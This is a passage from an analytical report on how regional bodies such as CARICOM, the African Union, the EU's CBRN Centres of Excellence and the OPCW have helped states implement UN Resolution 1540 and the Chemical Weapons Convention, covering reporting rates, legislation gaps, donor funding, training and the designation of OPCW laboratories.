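Finlay writes that every country in the region had reported to the 1540 Committee by 2014 and treats this as an early result of the programme, but the dates of the first reports do not support him very well. The table gives these dates for six CARICOM members, mainly from the 1540 Committee's country matrices, including those for Jamaica, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Saint Lucia. Dominica's date comes from its UN mission's *Note verbale dated 2008/04/17 from the Permanent Mission of Dominica* (2009). The last column follows Hamilton's account of the region's laws in April 2019.

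| State | First report | Before or after June 2009 | Law on strategic goods by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 5 April 2005 | Before | Yes, for nuclear and radioactive material |
| Trinidad and Tobago | April 2006 | Before | No |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 6 November 2006 | Before | No |
| Dominica | 17 April 2008 | Before | No |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 17 September 2008 | Before | No |
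| Saint Lucia | 3 December 2009 | After | No |

Five of the six had reported before Hamilton started. The outreach that led to his appointment may still have helped prompt those reports. CARICOM states attended a forum on the resolution in the Dominican Republic in February 2008, Dominica reported two months later, and Saint Vincent reported three months after the ambassadors made their proposal. But governments elsewhere were also catching up in these years. By its 2013 review, the 1540 Committee (2013) had first reports from 171 of 193 UN members, 42 more than in April 2006, and most of those 42 were outside the Caribbean.

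The record on follow-up reports is slightly better. Jamaica sent more information in 2013 and 2015. Saint Vincent sent nothing further for more than eleven years, then reported again in April 2020, seven months after its official took part in the Barbados course. Antigua and Barbuda also sent someone to the course, and the committee's experts had visited the country in 2015, but by December 2020 it had still submitted only its 2006 report.

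The programme achieved little on legislation, which is a harder test than reports. Around the time it began, no CARICOM member had a comprehensive export control law, and Hamilton wrote in 2012 that this was still the case. In April 2019 he told a workshop for Caribbean parliamentarians that only Jamaica and Grenada had relevant legislation. Jamaica had passed a nuclear safety act in 2015. Hamilton thought Grenada's law was inadequate because it set up no regulator to enforce it. Trinidad and Tobago, which has by far the largest chemical industry, had no law that dealt directly with the misuse of such goods.

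After ten years, two of fourteen states had a law, and neither law fully implemented the resolution. According to the 1540 Committee's matrix, Jamaica's act deals with nuclear and radioactive material, contains export and import controls, and creates a Hazardous Substances Regulatory Authority. For chemical weapons, the committee instead cited the Firearms Act of 1967, which covers ammunition filled with "any noxious liquid, gas or other thing", and marked the entry with a question mark. It left the boxes for making, acquiring and possessing biological weapons blank.

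Jamaica also had its own reason to legislate. It runs a research reactor, and in January 2014 it signed an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency for uranium fuel. A country with a reactor needs a nuclear regulator whether or not a regional coordinator asks for one. Hamilton's programme may have helped with the act, but Jamaica would be a poor example of what a model law can do in a country without that need.

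Antigua and Barbuda is closer to the typical case. In the section on export controls, the 1540 Committee cites a 1948 act on radioactive minerals and two laws on plant and animal health, each with a question mark. It entered nothing for brokers, trans-shipment or checks on the final buyer, the gaps the model law was supposed to fill. Hamilton's count of two states seems right for laws that control trade in the ingredients, but it is a little low if it means all laws against these weapons, because Antigua has an act that bans biological weapons outright.

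The committee's blanks may simply mean that nobody sent it the information. But Hamilton's count comes from the official who had spent ten years trying to get these laws passed, and he had good reason to mention any others.

He blames the shortfall on how governments see the threat. Ministers do not expect anyone to route weapons parts through their ports, so they give bills on the subject low priority. Companies in the region mostly regard licences as an obstacle to trade. Hamilton answered that controls attract investment, because supplier countries restrict the sale of advanced goods to places without them. The argument is reasonable, but it persuaded few cabinets, and Trinidad's experience since then weakens it. Trinidad had no such law in 2019 and still attracted two American proposals for AI data centres in 2026, though neither company has committed to building one.

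A shortage of drafting skills can't explain the result either, since the region had a model text and people to help adapt it. Only a cabinet and a parliament could take the remaining step. The same applies to the Caribbean Control List, which Hamilton said in 2019 was still not binding in any member state. He said the list had nevertheless had a measurable effect, but gave no measurement.

### The UN's regional centre

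UNLIREC, UNODA's centre in Peru for Latin America and the Caribbean, also provided assistance on Resolution 1540, separately from CARICOM's coordinator. The US State Department funded this work, which covered Belize, the Dominican Republic, Grenada, Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago. According to UNLIREC (2015), fifteen months of consultations with these governments ended in a two-day workshop in March 2015, where officials discussed licensing, control lists and the financing of proliferation.

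The centre worked with five states and Hamilton with fourteen, so the centre could spend longer on each. On 20 March 2015, three days before the workshop, Grenada became the first Caribbean state to give the 1540 Committee a voluntary national action plan, a list of what a government intends to do and in what order. Jamaica passed its nuclear act that June. Both states with relevant laws in 2019 had received close individual attention as well as regional advice, but so had Belize and Trinidad and Tobago, which passed none. With so few cases and so much overlap between the programmes, nobody can say which one led to the laws.

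Eight governments attended the 2015 workshop, along with eleven other bodies, including CARICOM, the University of Georgia's centre, the Stimson Center, an American nuclear laboratory and a private law firm. Finlay had warned that well-meaning donors who fail to coordinate overtax officials in poor countries. In a small foreign ministry, one person may handle the resolution along with a dozen other subjects and have to attend all the workshops. A regional coordinator can protect such officials by dealing with donors for them, but only if the donors agree to go through the coordinator.

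In 2019, fifteen years after Resolution 1540 was adopted, UNLIREC was still reporting basic problems. In a presentation for parliamentarians, it described weak trade controls and enforcement. At a Caribbean seminar that the centre held in Belize later that year, an expert from the 1540 Committee (2019) reminded participants that the resolution obliges every state to pass laws.

### Success story or performance

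Sarah Shirazyan calls CARICOM's work on the resolution a success story. She thinks a regional organisation can do much to help implement a UN obligation under four conditions. The organisation must back the goal politically, through a major decision or programme, and have a dedicated coordinator or unit. The work must have continued funding and benefit both the UN and the region, as port security and disaster response did in the Caribbean. She bases these conditions on CARICOM, the African Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which stood out for their leadership. The last two gave the work to an internal unit.

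CARICOM met all four conditions, at least while the donors were paying. But Shirazyan picked her cases because they were active, so she has no failures to compare them with and can't tell which conditions matter most. One possible comparison, from Finlay's book, is the Stimson Center's attempt at the same approach in the Middle East. Governments there did not adopt it, which fits Shirazyan's condition about political backing.

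Her evidence of success in the Caribbean consists of the legal review, the model law, the training and Hamilton's good relations with the UN. She mentions no country that adopted the model law. Her conditions may well explain why a regional programme keeps going, but the Caribbean met them and its parliaments still passed almost nothing. To get laws passed, a region also seems to need a minister in each capital who wants the bill enough to find time for it, a condition missing from her list.

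Hamilton's early view was as favourable as hers. In Finlay's book he described CARICOM as transformed from an "inactive bystander" into an active participant, with several ministries in each country now working on a subject they had ignored before 2008. He conceded that much remained to be done. He was describing his own programme, but the claim is modest enough to believe, and the stream of courses, requests and visits supports it.

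By 2024 Hamilton's tone had changed. In *Beyond Performative Non-Proliferation*, a letter to a UN journal on the resolution, he described earnest officials with too many treaties to report on and too little money. He wrote that their efforts were often "performative", consisting of firm statements of support, token measures, and forms with little substance. More states were sending reports, but the extra reports had not produced matrices with solid laws in them. Trained people also kept leaving, so agencies lost their expertise and their long-term plans.

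His letter is about poorer countries in general, not CARICOM in particular. Between 2021 and 2023 he had run a similar programme for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. But he includes Latin America and the Caribbean among the regions where activity had risen without a matching rise in quality, and the Caribbean figures fit that description closely. He does not blame the officials, and thinks such behaviour may be inevitable given their resources and the competing demands of food, health and schools.

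Staff turnover is a better argument for a coordinator than any in Shirazyan's article. National contacts changed so often that the 2019 course in Barbados was meant especially for new ones, while Hamilton stayed for a decade and knew the files of all fourteen governments. The drawback is that the whole region risked losing much of its expertise if Hamilton left, just as a small ministry does when it has only one expert.

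In 2024 Hamilton saw most promise in national bodies that handle chemical, biological and nuclear materials together, such as Jamaica's Hazardous Substances Regulatory Authority. These bodies issue licences and inspect the sites that hold dangerous materials, which forces a government to go beyond statements. But the smallest islands are the least able to afford one. Jamaica has nearly three million people, and much smaller states like Grenada or Dominica would face, in setting one up, the same problem that led the region to pool its expertise.

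### Who paid, and what is left

Foreign governments paid for nearly everything that the published accounts mention. The United States funded Hamilton's post, and it funded the legal work through a State Department programme on export controls. The US Department of Energy supported workshops and training. Canada helped fund the Kingston workshop in 2009 and later became a larger donor. According to Hamilton, it gave the Caribbean programme more than CDN$1.1 million between 2015 and April 2019.

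The Canadian money comes to roughly CDN$250,000 a year, or about CDN$18,000 for each of the fourteen governments. That is probably less than any of them would have paid for one specialist lawyer. The figure excludes any continuing American contribution, but a shared coordinator would have been cheap even at double the price. The members still might not have been willing to pay, given that some Pacific governments balked at $1,000 for advice on telecommunications. None of the accounts of the programme mentions a regular contribution from Caribbean treasuries.

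Hamilton was still signing letters as coordinator in July 2019. By 2021 he was working for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and *Mr. O'Neil Hamilton*, a profile from the University of the West Indies' Centre for Biosecurity Studies, describes him as the "immediate former" coordinator. CARICOM does not appear to have named a successor. The programme may have ended when he left, or it may survive in reduced form inside the secretariat.

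What remains is mostly the review of laws, the model law, the unofficial control list, and the customs officers who took the courses and have not yet moved on. The network of national contacts also survives, but the UN now maintains it. In December 2025 the 1540 Committee trained contacts from all of Latin America and the Caribbean together in Panama, whereas the 2019 course in Barbados was only for CARICOM members. Antigua and Barbuda updated its entry in the list of contacts in December 2025, according to the committee's *What's New?*.

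The committee has begun revising every country's matrix for a full review of the resolution in 2027 and asked governments for new information by the end of May 2026, according to UNODA's *1540er* (2026). Most Caribbean governments will have had to prepare their answers without a regional coordinator to remind them. The new matrices should show whether any of these governments has passed the model law since Hamilton left.

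## How Africa coordinated Resolution 1540 across a continent

Africa has 54 UN member states, nearly four times as many as O'Neil Hamilton served in the Caribbean. They range from Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, to Seychelles, with little more than 100,000. The African Union (AU), the continent's main political organisation, gave the job of coordinating their work on Resolution 1540 to an official who already had another job. The UN has its own coordinator for Africa, and since 2010 the European Union has built a third network, which covers half the continent.

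### A second job for a division head

In 2011 the Security Council called for closer cooperation between the 1540 Committee and regional organisations. Later that year the African Union (AU) made Tarek Sharif, head of its defence and security division, its regional coordinator for the resolution. In January 2013 the AU's Assembly of heads of state and government called for full implementation and asked the AU's staff to support member states. Admore Kambudzi, then acting director of the AU's peace and security department, recounted these steps at a conference in 2016.

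The arrangement was cheap and had political weight. Sharif could point to a decision by the continent's leaders, and most African governments keep an ambassador in Addis Ababa. But he also had a division to run, and if he gave the resolution one day in five, each of the AU's 55 members would have had about five hours of his time a year.

The AU therefore worked mainly through large meetings. At its 2016 conference in Addis Ababa, funded by South Korea, the United States and the EU, it tried to match requests for help with donors, which the 1540 Committee had struggled to do. Sixteen AU members had made formal requests. The AU had reviewed these with donors in Vienna the previous September, and at the conference it arranged private talks between the donors and the states seeking help.

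In its review that year, the committee called the conference the first to bring the two sides together, according to Kasprzyk's article *AU must continue curbing weapons of mass destruction*, written for the Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute. A better test of the conference's success would be how many of the sixteen requests led to a law or a trained office. Kasprzyk wrote after the conference and thought well of it, but does not give that number.

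His article does suggest that individual attention works better. By 2016 the committee's experts had visited seven African states, and three (Lesotho, Malawi and Niger) had drawn up national action plans for the resolution. Only three of the other 47 had one. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the visits, since the experts go only where governments invite them, and those governments are probably already interested.

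### The UN coordinator and the national contacts

UNODA has a regional coordinator for Africa, apparently full-time, who also works from Addis Ababa. UNODA's job notice *Political Affairs Officer* places one such official at the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, reporting to the unit in New York that supports the 1540 Committee.

Jiaming Miao, formerly deputy director of the UN's disarmament centre for Africa, took over as coordinator in 2026. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) describes some of his early work. In March he spoke at a course in Uganda on stopping illicit transfers of chemicals. In late April he attended a biological weapons workshop in Liberia, which had last reported to the committee in 2013. He gave officials templates for a new report and discussed updating the country's list of contacts. UNODA also planned a July workshop in The Gambia, which has never submitted a report.

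The table compares the three coordinators' reach, assuming that a full-time official has 180 working days a year and that Sharif spent a fifth of his time on the resolution.

| | CARICOM coordinator | AU division head | UN coordinator for Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| States served | 14 | 55 | 54 |
| Days per state per year | 13 | Less than 1 | 3 |
| Main route into governments | Officials he had known for years | Ambassadors in Addis Ababa and the AU Assembly | National contacts |

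Three days a year is enough for a visit and some follow-up letters. Drafting a bill with a justice ministry would take much longer, so the coordinator has to rely on the national points of contact. José Javier De La Gasca, the Ecuadorian diplomat who then chaired the committee, told a training course that 42 African states had named one by November 2024, five of them for the first time in the preceding year (De La Gasca 2024, *Opening remarks*).

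The committee and the AU held the first two courses for African contacts in August 2018 and March 2019. The third was not held until November 2024, so an official who became a contact in mid-2019 would have waited more than five years for training. If African contacts change jobs as often as Caribbean ones did, many of those trained in 2019 had probably left by 2024.

Donors paid for these courses too. The EU funded the 2019 course, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) Points of Contact Training*, and South Korea and the United States funded the 2024 one. But the AU paid for at least one workshop itself, according to another United Nations notice.

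A contact's usefulness also depends on where he or she works. According to UNODA's *Strengthening the African Network of National Points of Contact* (2024), the panel on this subject included officials from the Cameroonian president's office, the office of Nigeria's national security adviser and Angola's arms control authority. Mozambique's contact was the military adviser at its mission in New York. An official in a president's office can call the ministries to a meeting, while a diplomat in New York can meet the committee's experts at short notice but has to ask the capital what the customs service does.

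At the end of the course, 93 per cent of participants said it had made their role completely or considerably clearer. Representatives of states that had never reported to the committee promised to do so as early as possible.

### Counting Africa's reports

When the 1540 Committee completed its review in December 2016, 41 of Africa's 54 states had submitted a first report. The other 13 were among 17 UN members that had never done so. According to *Towards the Next Decade* (Bosman, 2024), six more African states had reported by the next review, in November 2022: the Central African Republic, Comoros, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. By then, 47 African states and 185 UN members overall had reported.

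The total then stopped rising. The chair of the 1540 Committee gave it as 185 in November 2025, and Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, gave the same number in March 2026. By then, nobody had kept the promises made in Addis Ababa sixteen months earlier.

Horn Observer's *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report* lists the eight states that have not submitted a report under Resolution 1540: North Korea and seven African states, namely Chad, Eswatini, The Gambia, Guinea, Mali, Mauritania and Somalia. Mali and Somalia are fighting insurgencies and have more urgent problems than a missing report. But The Gambia and Eswatini are at peace and have fewer than three million people each, so they are the sort of state a regional coordinator should be able to help.

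A first report shows only that a government managed to produce one. Liberia counts as one of the 47 because of a thirteen-year-old document. The committee's matrices are more informative. De La Gasca said that its experts had recorded 38 per cent of the possible measures in Africa at the 2022 review, about eight points more than in 2016. Kasprzyk puts the 2016 figure at 28 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, 41 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, and 85 per cent in Western Europe and similar states.

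Some of Africa's rise may come from better information, because the committee can learn from a state's first report about laws that already existed. If the six new reporters went from almost no recorded measures to 40 per cent, that alone would raise the average for 54 states by more than four points, about half the gain. The real effect is probably smaller, because the experts also look up laws themselves.

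Progress has also been weakest in border and export controls, the work that most needs specialists. Africa's recorded measures in this area grew by only 4 per cent between the two reviews, one of the lowest increases of any region, according to Isabel Bosman, a researcher at the South African Institute of International Affairs.

### The EU's Centres of Excellence

In May 2010 the EU launched its Centres of Excellence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which are networks of officials rather than laboratories. Each partner government appoints a national focal point and a national team from several ministries. A regional secretariat links the teams in neighbouring countries and holds round-table meetings, usually twice a year, where they agree on projects to propose to the European Commission.

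The work starts with a questionnaire of about 300 questions on laws, institutions and dangerous materials. Experts from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, help the national team answer it. The gaps it reveals form the basis of a national action plan, which the government can also show to other donors. The network deals with epidemics and industrial accidents as well as weapons, so health and environment ministries have their own reasons to take part.

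Three of the eight regional secretariats served Africa in October 2017, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018).

| Region | Host of secretariat | Partner countries | National teams | Finished questionnaires | Action plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Atlantic Façade | Morocco | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Eastern and Central Africa | Kenya | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
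| North Africa and Sahel | Algeria | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The EU network had 27 African partners, counting Morocco once although it belongs to two regions. They included only two of the seven African states that have never reported to the 1540 Committee, Mali and Mauritania. The network thus had few links with the governments that were hardest for the UN to reach.

The shared projects mostly bought training, advice and equipment. A €3.5 million project supported nuclear security in Eastern and Central Africa, and another of the same size helped the Atlantic countries manage disease outbreaks. A third, of €2.6 million, set up a mobile laboratory for haemorrhagic fevers in West Africa. A smaller sum, €240,000, paid for help with national response plans in Ghana and Kenya. None of the projects on the auditors' list created inspectors who could work in several countries.

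### What the auditors found

The Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, has examined the network twice. In 2014 it looked at how the Commission had set up the network and chosen its first 40 projects, under a budget of €109 million for 2009 to 2013. It concluded that the network could reduce risks from outside the EU but was unfinished. The secretariats lacked technical expertise, and the partner countries had too little say in choosing projects.

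The second audit, published in 2018, also covered the partner countries' own work, the monitoring of results, and follow-up on the auditors' six earlier recommendations. The budget for 2014 to 2020 was €130 million. The auditors visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon but no African country, and only five of the eight secretariats answered their survey, so their conclusions about Africa rest mostly on documents.

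| Recommendation of 2014 | Position in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Concentrate money where it matters most to EU security | Not carried out |
| Add technical expertise to the regional secretariats | Carried out |
| Give EU delegations, the EU's embassies, a larger role | Partly carried out |
| Involve partner countries in starting and running projects | Carried out |
| Shorten the wait between proposing a project and starting it | Partly carried out; still 18 months or more on average |
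| Improve cooperation between the bodies that decide and those that carry out the work | Carried out |

The Commission had responded to the complaint about expertise by sending six resident experts to seven secretariats. The experts trained officials, prepared meetings and helped to write project specifications, and the partner countries liked them. But one expert for a region of about ten countries has hardly more time for each country than Hamilton had. The auditors also doubted that outside support for the national teams could last.

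The secretariats also have no authority over anyone. They arrange meetings, pass on information and follow projects "to a certain extent". Focal points often lack standing in their own governments, and some national teams have a weak legal mandate. Governments mostly wanted projects for their own needs, and about 70 per cent of the activities the auditors could classify were national rather than regional. One African secretariat found a better way to use the money. When contractors' plans didn't match what the Atlantic countries needed, the region hired local experts to define the needs first.

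The auditors and the Commission disagreed over the recommendation that the Commission had not carried out. The auditors said the most direct risks to the EU came from the Middle East, its eastern neighbours and North Africa, but the Atlantic region had received the largest share of recent project money. The Commission replied that Ebola had started outside the EU's neighbourhood and still threatened Europeans, and that it could not force countries to cooperate. Its point about disease is good, though it was defending its own programme. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' special report No 14/2018* (2018), ministers sided with the auditors and asked the Commission to set priorities by risk.

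Following that advice strictly would have left less for countries such as Togo and Benin. When a region relies on a foreign donor, the donor may rank the region's needs by how much they threaten the donor.

Annual spending per partner country was already falling, from roughly €500,000 to €320,000 between the two audits. The number of partner countries rose from 43 to 58 over that period, while average annual spending fell from about €22 million to €19 million. The Joint Research Centre cut the staff time it gave the network from 200 person-months in 2015 to 105 in 2017. Countries then waited an average of 19 months for a workshop on their questionnaire or plan.

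### How a coordinating office fails

A coordinating office can remain in place but stop working properly. At the start of 2026 the Security Council had not appointed a chair for the 1540 Committee, so the United States, which held the Council's presidency in March, delivered the committee's annual briefing. The committee's group of experts also had vacancies, so a coordinator in Addis Ababa had fewer people to answer governments' requests. Laura Navalta, a British diplomat who works with the committee, told UNODA that the committee's members had gone through six drafts of a 2025 work programme without agreeing on one. They adopted the 2026 programme after a single draft, but Navalta said that vacancies and UN staff cuts would still slow the work.

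The AU's extra duty is even easier to lose, because a division head can stop doing it without creating a vacancy. In August 2026 the AU and UNODA held a workshop in Addis Ababa on biological security and trade controls. The African Union (2026) called it their first jointly convened regional workshop on Resolution 1540, although the AU had co-hosted the 2018 and 2019 courses with UNODA's support. The AU's contact for the event was the head of a different division, which deals with demobilising fighters and reforming security forces, and the press release does not mention a coordinator for the resolution.

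The workshop's participants listed what still needed doing, including turning international duties into national law, naming the responsible authorities and finding lasting funding. Ten years earlier, Kasprzyk had expected the AU to move on to model laws, common export controls and help with reports after 2016, and the list had changed very little since.

There were always plenty of meetings. The committee took part in 26 outreach events between August 2025 and March 2026. In December 2025 UNODA, South Africa, Germany and the EU's export control programme held one in Pretoria on trade in strategic goods, according to UNODA's *African States explore incentives, challenges and solutions*. Donors can pay for a workshop within one budget year and count who came, whereas a law may take several years and depends on a parliament they don't control.

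The EU network's projects delivered most of what was promised, but contractors repeated the same introductory courses in several projects, partly because they could not find the earlier material. Few training activities continued after a project ended. The Commission had set no clear measures of success, so the auditors could not tell whether any country had become better at preventing or handling an incident.

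The network often cites Zambia as an exception. At the network's annual meeting, Zambia won the prize for the best national success for revising its counter-terrorism law in 2015, which led to a national centre whose duties include detecting and controlling CBRN risks. The award does not show how much the EU's help contributed, but the law and the centre are at least results that outsiders can check. The age of a country's last report and the number of months it waits for an answer to a request would be almost as easy to publish, and would reveal a failing coordinator sooner than attendance figures do.

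Having three networks also creates work. A government may have one action plan for Resolution 1540, another for nuclear security and a third from the EU network, and in Comoros or Seychelles one person may well have to write all three. Contacts at the 2024 course wanted to align the plans. The problem had come up by 2016, when the title of *Non-proliferation assistance*, an Arms Control Law blog post about an AU seminar, included the question of whether there was "a proliferation of national focal points".

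In May 2026 UNODA held the first meeting of the regional coordinators for Africa, Asia and the Pacific, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. UNODA did not list CARICOM among them. Two months earlier, UN agencies had met to discuss sharing costs because donor money was getting scarcer.

UNODA has also proposed a programme on Resolution 1540 for small island developing states, which would group countries by size and circumstances as well as by region. Its support unit presented the idea to donor governments in Paris in February 2026, and the coordinators for Africa, the Pacific and the Americas are working on it together. In June the unit was still seeking funding.

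## Sharing training and laboratories under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Small states get more practical help under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under Resolution 1540, because the OPCW employs chemists and inspectors and can call on a worldwide network of laboratories. Sharing laboratories reduces the need for specialists more than the OPCW's courses do, because a few chemists can analyse samples from many countries, while a course trains a few people for each country.

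### Emergency training in the Caribbean

The 2007 Cricket World Cup, for which the islands pooled police and soldiers, prompted the OPCW's first regional training in the Caribbean. By 2013, the group taking part had grown to include ten countries, CARICOM and the Caribbean's disaster management agency, according to the British government's *Jamaica hosts Nobel Peace Prize Winners for regional Chemical Weapons Training* (2013). Britain paid for the yearly course and wanted it to lead to a regional response to major chemical incidents.

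The course has since become less regular. The one held in Barbados in February 2025 was the first since January 2023, according to Searchlight's *Ten Caribbean states in UK-supported chemical warfare agents detection and identification training* (2025). Twelve services from ten countries took part. Grenada and St Vincent sent police, Belize and Trinidad and Tobago sent soldiers, Dominica sent its fire and ambulance service, and Antigua sent its government analysts. After an introduction to the treaty, the trainees put on protective equipment and practised detecting chemical warfare agents and toxic industrial chemicals. The week ended with a simulated incident.

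Barbados hosted a second group in 2026. Instructors from North America, Europe and Argentina taught trainees to detect, sample and identify chemicals and to secure a contaminated area, according to Barbados Today's *Caribbean ports face chemical risks despite no domestic threat*. Anthony Headley, who directs the country's Environmental Protection Department, said the methods are basically the same for warfare agents and other toxic chemicals. His concerns in Barbados are pesticides and the chlorine used to treat the water supply.

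Headley counts more than 68 Barbadians trained since 2007, at least three of them as instructors. That is about four people a year, and some will have changed jobs, as the region's customs officers did. Barbados called on its trainees when white powder turned up at a trade union's offices, and again at a recent fire.

These courses mainly cover emergencies. A police officer who can recognise a nerve agent still can't tell whether a methanol plant has declared its production correctly. They overlap with verification in sampling, since an inspector and a first responder both have to take a clean sample and keep a record of everyone who handles it.

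### Thirteen customs services in Brisbane

The OPCW's 2025 training in Brisbane was closer to verification. Fifteen officials from 13 Pacific countries, including Australia and Timor-Leste, spent a week learning to detect smuggled chemicals (Oceania Customs Organisation, 2025). Australian border officers demonstrated X-ray scanners, chemical trace detectors and detector dogs, and the trainees learned how smugglers hide chemicals in refrigerated containers. An officer who fails to recognise a listed chemical leaves a gap in the trade figures that OPCW staff compare between countries.

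Fifteen people from 13 countries took part, so at least 11 countries sent only one person. Tuvalu's trainee, Falesala Imalesa Kofe, said that she had used tools that were new to her and planned to mentor colleagues who had not attended. Her department's ability to recognise chemical weapons ingredients may depend largely on how well she mentors them. The demonstrations are of limited use to a service that owns no scanner or dogs.

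The officers also agreed to update their countries' systems for identifying suspicious chemical shipments and to write joint procedures for handling dangerous substances. If they follow through, the joint procedures may be more useful than the demonstrations, because customs officers who work the same way can help one another more easily. The OPCW also trained a Pacific group the year before, so it has a chance to check whether participants follow through.

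In December 2024, the OPCW and the World Customs Organization held a workshop in Angola for customs training institutions from Portuguese-speaking countries. OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) describes it as one of 58 activities in a year, attended in total by about 850 people from 46 African states. Teaching the people who run customs schools should have a longer-lasting effect than teaching individual officers, provided that the schools add the subject to their courses.

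### Meetings of national authorities

Through a regional network, officials from national authorities in Latin America and the Caribbean meet every year and have colleagues they can telephone. The OPCW also holds smaller meetings for the Caribbean. In June 2011, the OPCW met officials from 14 CARICOM members in Nassau to discuss import and export rules and the role of customs. The Bahamian deputy prime minister, Brent Symonette, told them that passing laws was one of their most significant obligations, according to the OPCW's *Workshop for CARICOM Members on Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2011).

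Twelve years later, 44 delegates from 12 Caribbean countries met in Bridgetown and heard much the same message. The OPCW (2023) emphasised that a state without comprehensive legislation may be unable to investigate or prosecute violations, and that even islands without a chemical industry need controls on trans-shipment. Trinidad and Tobago attended both events and still has no comprehensive legislation. Although the OPCW has held more than twenty regional meetings of national authorities in Africa, 27 African members still have only partial legislation or have reported none.

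Pairing two national authorities may help them more than a meeting would, because each sees how the other works. Under an OPCW scheme, Indian officials visited Kenya's national authority in June 2024, and Kenyan officials went to India that September. Algeria and Morocco have also offered to act as mentors. A short online course in April 2025 taught officials from four African states how to make declarations and prepare for inspections. Trinidad's treaty lawyers need these skills, which take far less time to teach than chemical detection.

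Countries in the same OPCW region cannot always train together, because they do not all share a language. OPCW notices for 2026 include an advanced emergency course for Latin America and the Caribbean, held in Costa Rica in Spanish, which is of little use to an English-speaking firefighter from Dominica. In Africa, the OPCW runs separate training for English and French speakers.

### Whether trained people work abroad

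Clive Rowland of the British defence ministry reminded the 2026 trainees that members of the convention are entitled to assistance and should also help others where they can. Britain had hoped from the start for a regional response. But the incidents that Headley mentioned were all in Barbados, and published accounts of the Caribbean courses do not mention anyone crossing to another island to deal with a chemical incident. Serious incidents are rare there, so there may have been no need. The lack of such cases also means that nobody has tested whether the islands would lend one another their specialists.

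Some trained people work across borders as teachers. Since 2016 the OPCW has used a centre in Jinja, Uganda, to build a core team of chemical emergency instructors for the East African Community, a regional bloc. Britain and a Czech fire service institute have provided money and technical support. The seventh round of training took place in December 2024, and the instructors had an online refresher course in April 2025.

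Lending a teacher is much easier than lending a responder or an inspector. Governments can fix the dates months ahead, the teacher needs no power to enter anyone's property, and the teacher's absence leaves nobody at home unprotected in an emergency. The East African scheme is therefore little evidence of whether neighbours would admit one another's inspectors.

### How a laboratory becomes designated

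OPCW inspectors can analyse some samples on site, but others go to designated laboratories, which the OPCW has approved after repeated tests. In November 2025 and January 2026, for example, OPCW teams collected 15 samples from three sites in Syria that might be connected with its former weapons programme. The OPCW (2026) said designated laboratories would analyse samples from the January visit and the results would go to Syria's national authority and the Executive Council.

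Any laboratory in a member state may apply for OPCW designation. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, candidates usually begin with a competency test, which prepares them for the harder proficiency tests. Their analysis of chemical warfare agents must also be accredited, meaning formally certified as meeting an international quality standard.

The OPCW runs a proficiency test about twice a year. One experienced laboratory prepares the samples and another helps mark the results. In slides on the procedure, Atas explains that each participant receives two sets of material, such as soil and an organic liquid. Each set has a sample, a blank of the same material with nothing added, and a control containing known chemicals. The participant has to find the chemicals the organisers added, prove what they are, and report before the deadline. In the test that ended in March 2026, the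 seven chemicals included thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water.

| Grade | What the laboratory did |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every added chemical, with enough data to prove each one |
| B | Missed one, or failed to prove it |
| C | Proved more chemicals than it missed |
| D | Proved fewer than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there, or missed the deadline |

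To qualify, a laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests and done well in its last three. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) defines success as three As, or two As and a B. A single C therefore disqualifies a laboratory until it has three newer results. The heavy penalty for a false positive makes sense, because wrongly reporting a nerve agent could contribute to a false accusation against a state.

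Designated laboratories must normally pass a test every calendar year. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), analysing real samples can also count towards keeping the designation. After a poor result, the OPCW may suspend a laboratory or withdraw its designation, and in both cases it stops sending the laboratory real samples. Under a 1998 OPCW note, a laboratory can regain a lost designation by proving that it meets the criteria again.

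Even established laboratories find the OPCW's tests hard. The OPCW (2025) gave only two of 17 regular participants an A in the test that ended in August 2025, and designated laboratories in Japan and Poland got Cs. Eleven of the 16 laboratories that submitted a report on time missed the same chemical. By March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for this kind of work in 24 countries, though four of the laboratories were suspended. Most belong to armed forces or defence research institutes. Small states seldom have such institutes, although Singapore has a designated laboratory. A separate designation for blood, urine and other biomedical samples requires more advanced instruments and skills.

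A candidate laboratory can get help through the OPCW's twinning programme, which pairs it with an experienced one. The two exchange staff, so the candidate's chemists can learn by working alongside people who already pass the tests.

### Candidates in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile

In 2019 the OPCW started a project, with British funding, to help African and Latin American laboratories qualify. Its fourth phase, which ended in 2023, supported six laboratories in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. According to the OPCW (2023), designated laboratories in Finland and Spain helped to run mock proficiency tests and training courses. OPCW staff also visited and assessed each candidate. Five of the six had taken a real test or the preparatory competency test since March 2022, and the OPCW said their results had improved.

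In March 2024 six chemists from Kenya and Nigeria spent a week at the OPCW's centre near The Hague, working on sample preparation, analytical procedures and reporting. By then the OPCW (2024) described the project's goal as a designated laboratory in Africa. Latin America already had one, Brazil's army laboratory, which qualified in 2021.

The four proficiency tests after that course, which ended between August 2024 and March 2026, show the candidates' progress. The table also includes Algeria and the other African entrants for comparison.

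| Laboratory | August 2024 | March 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, food and drug agency | Did not enter | D | C | B |
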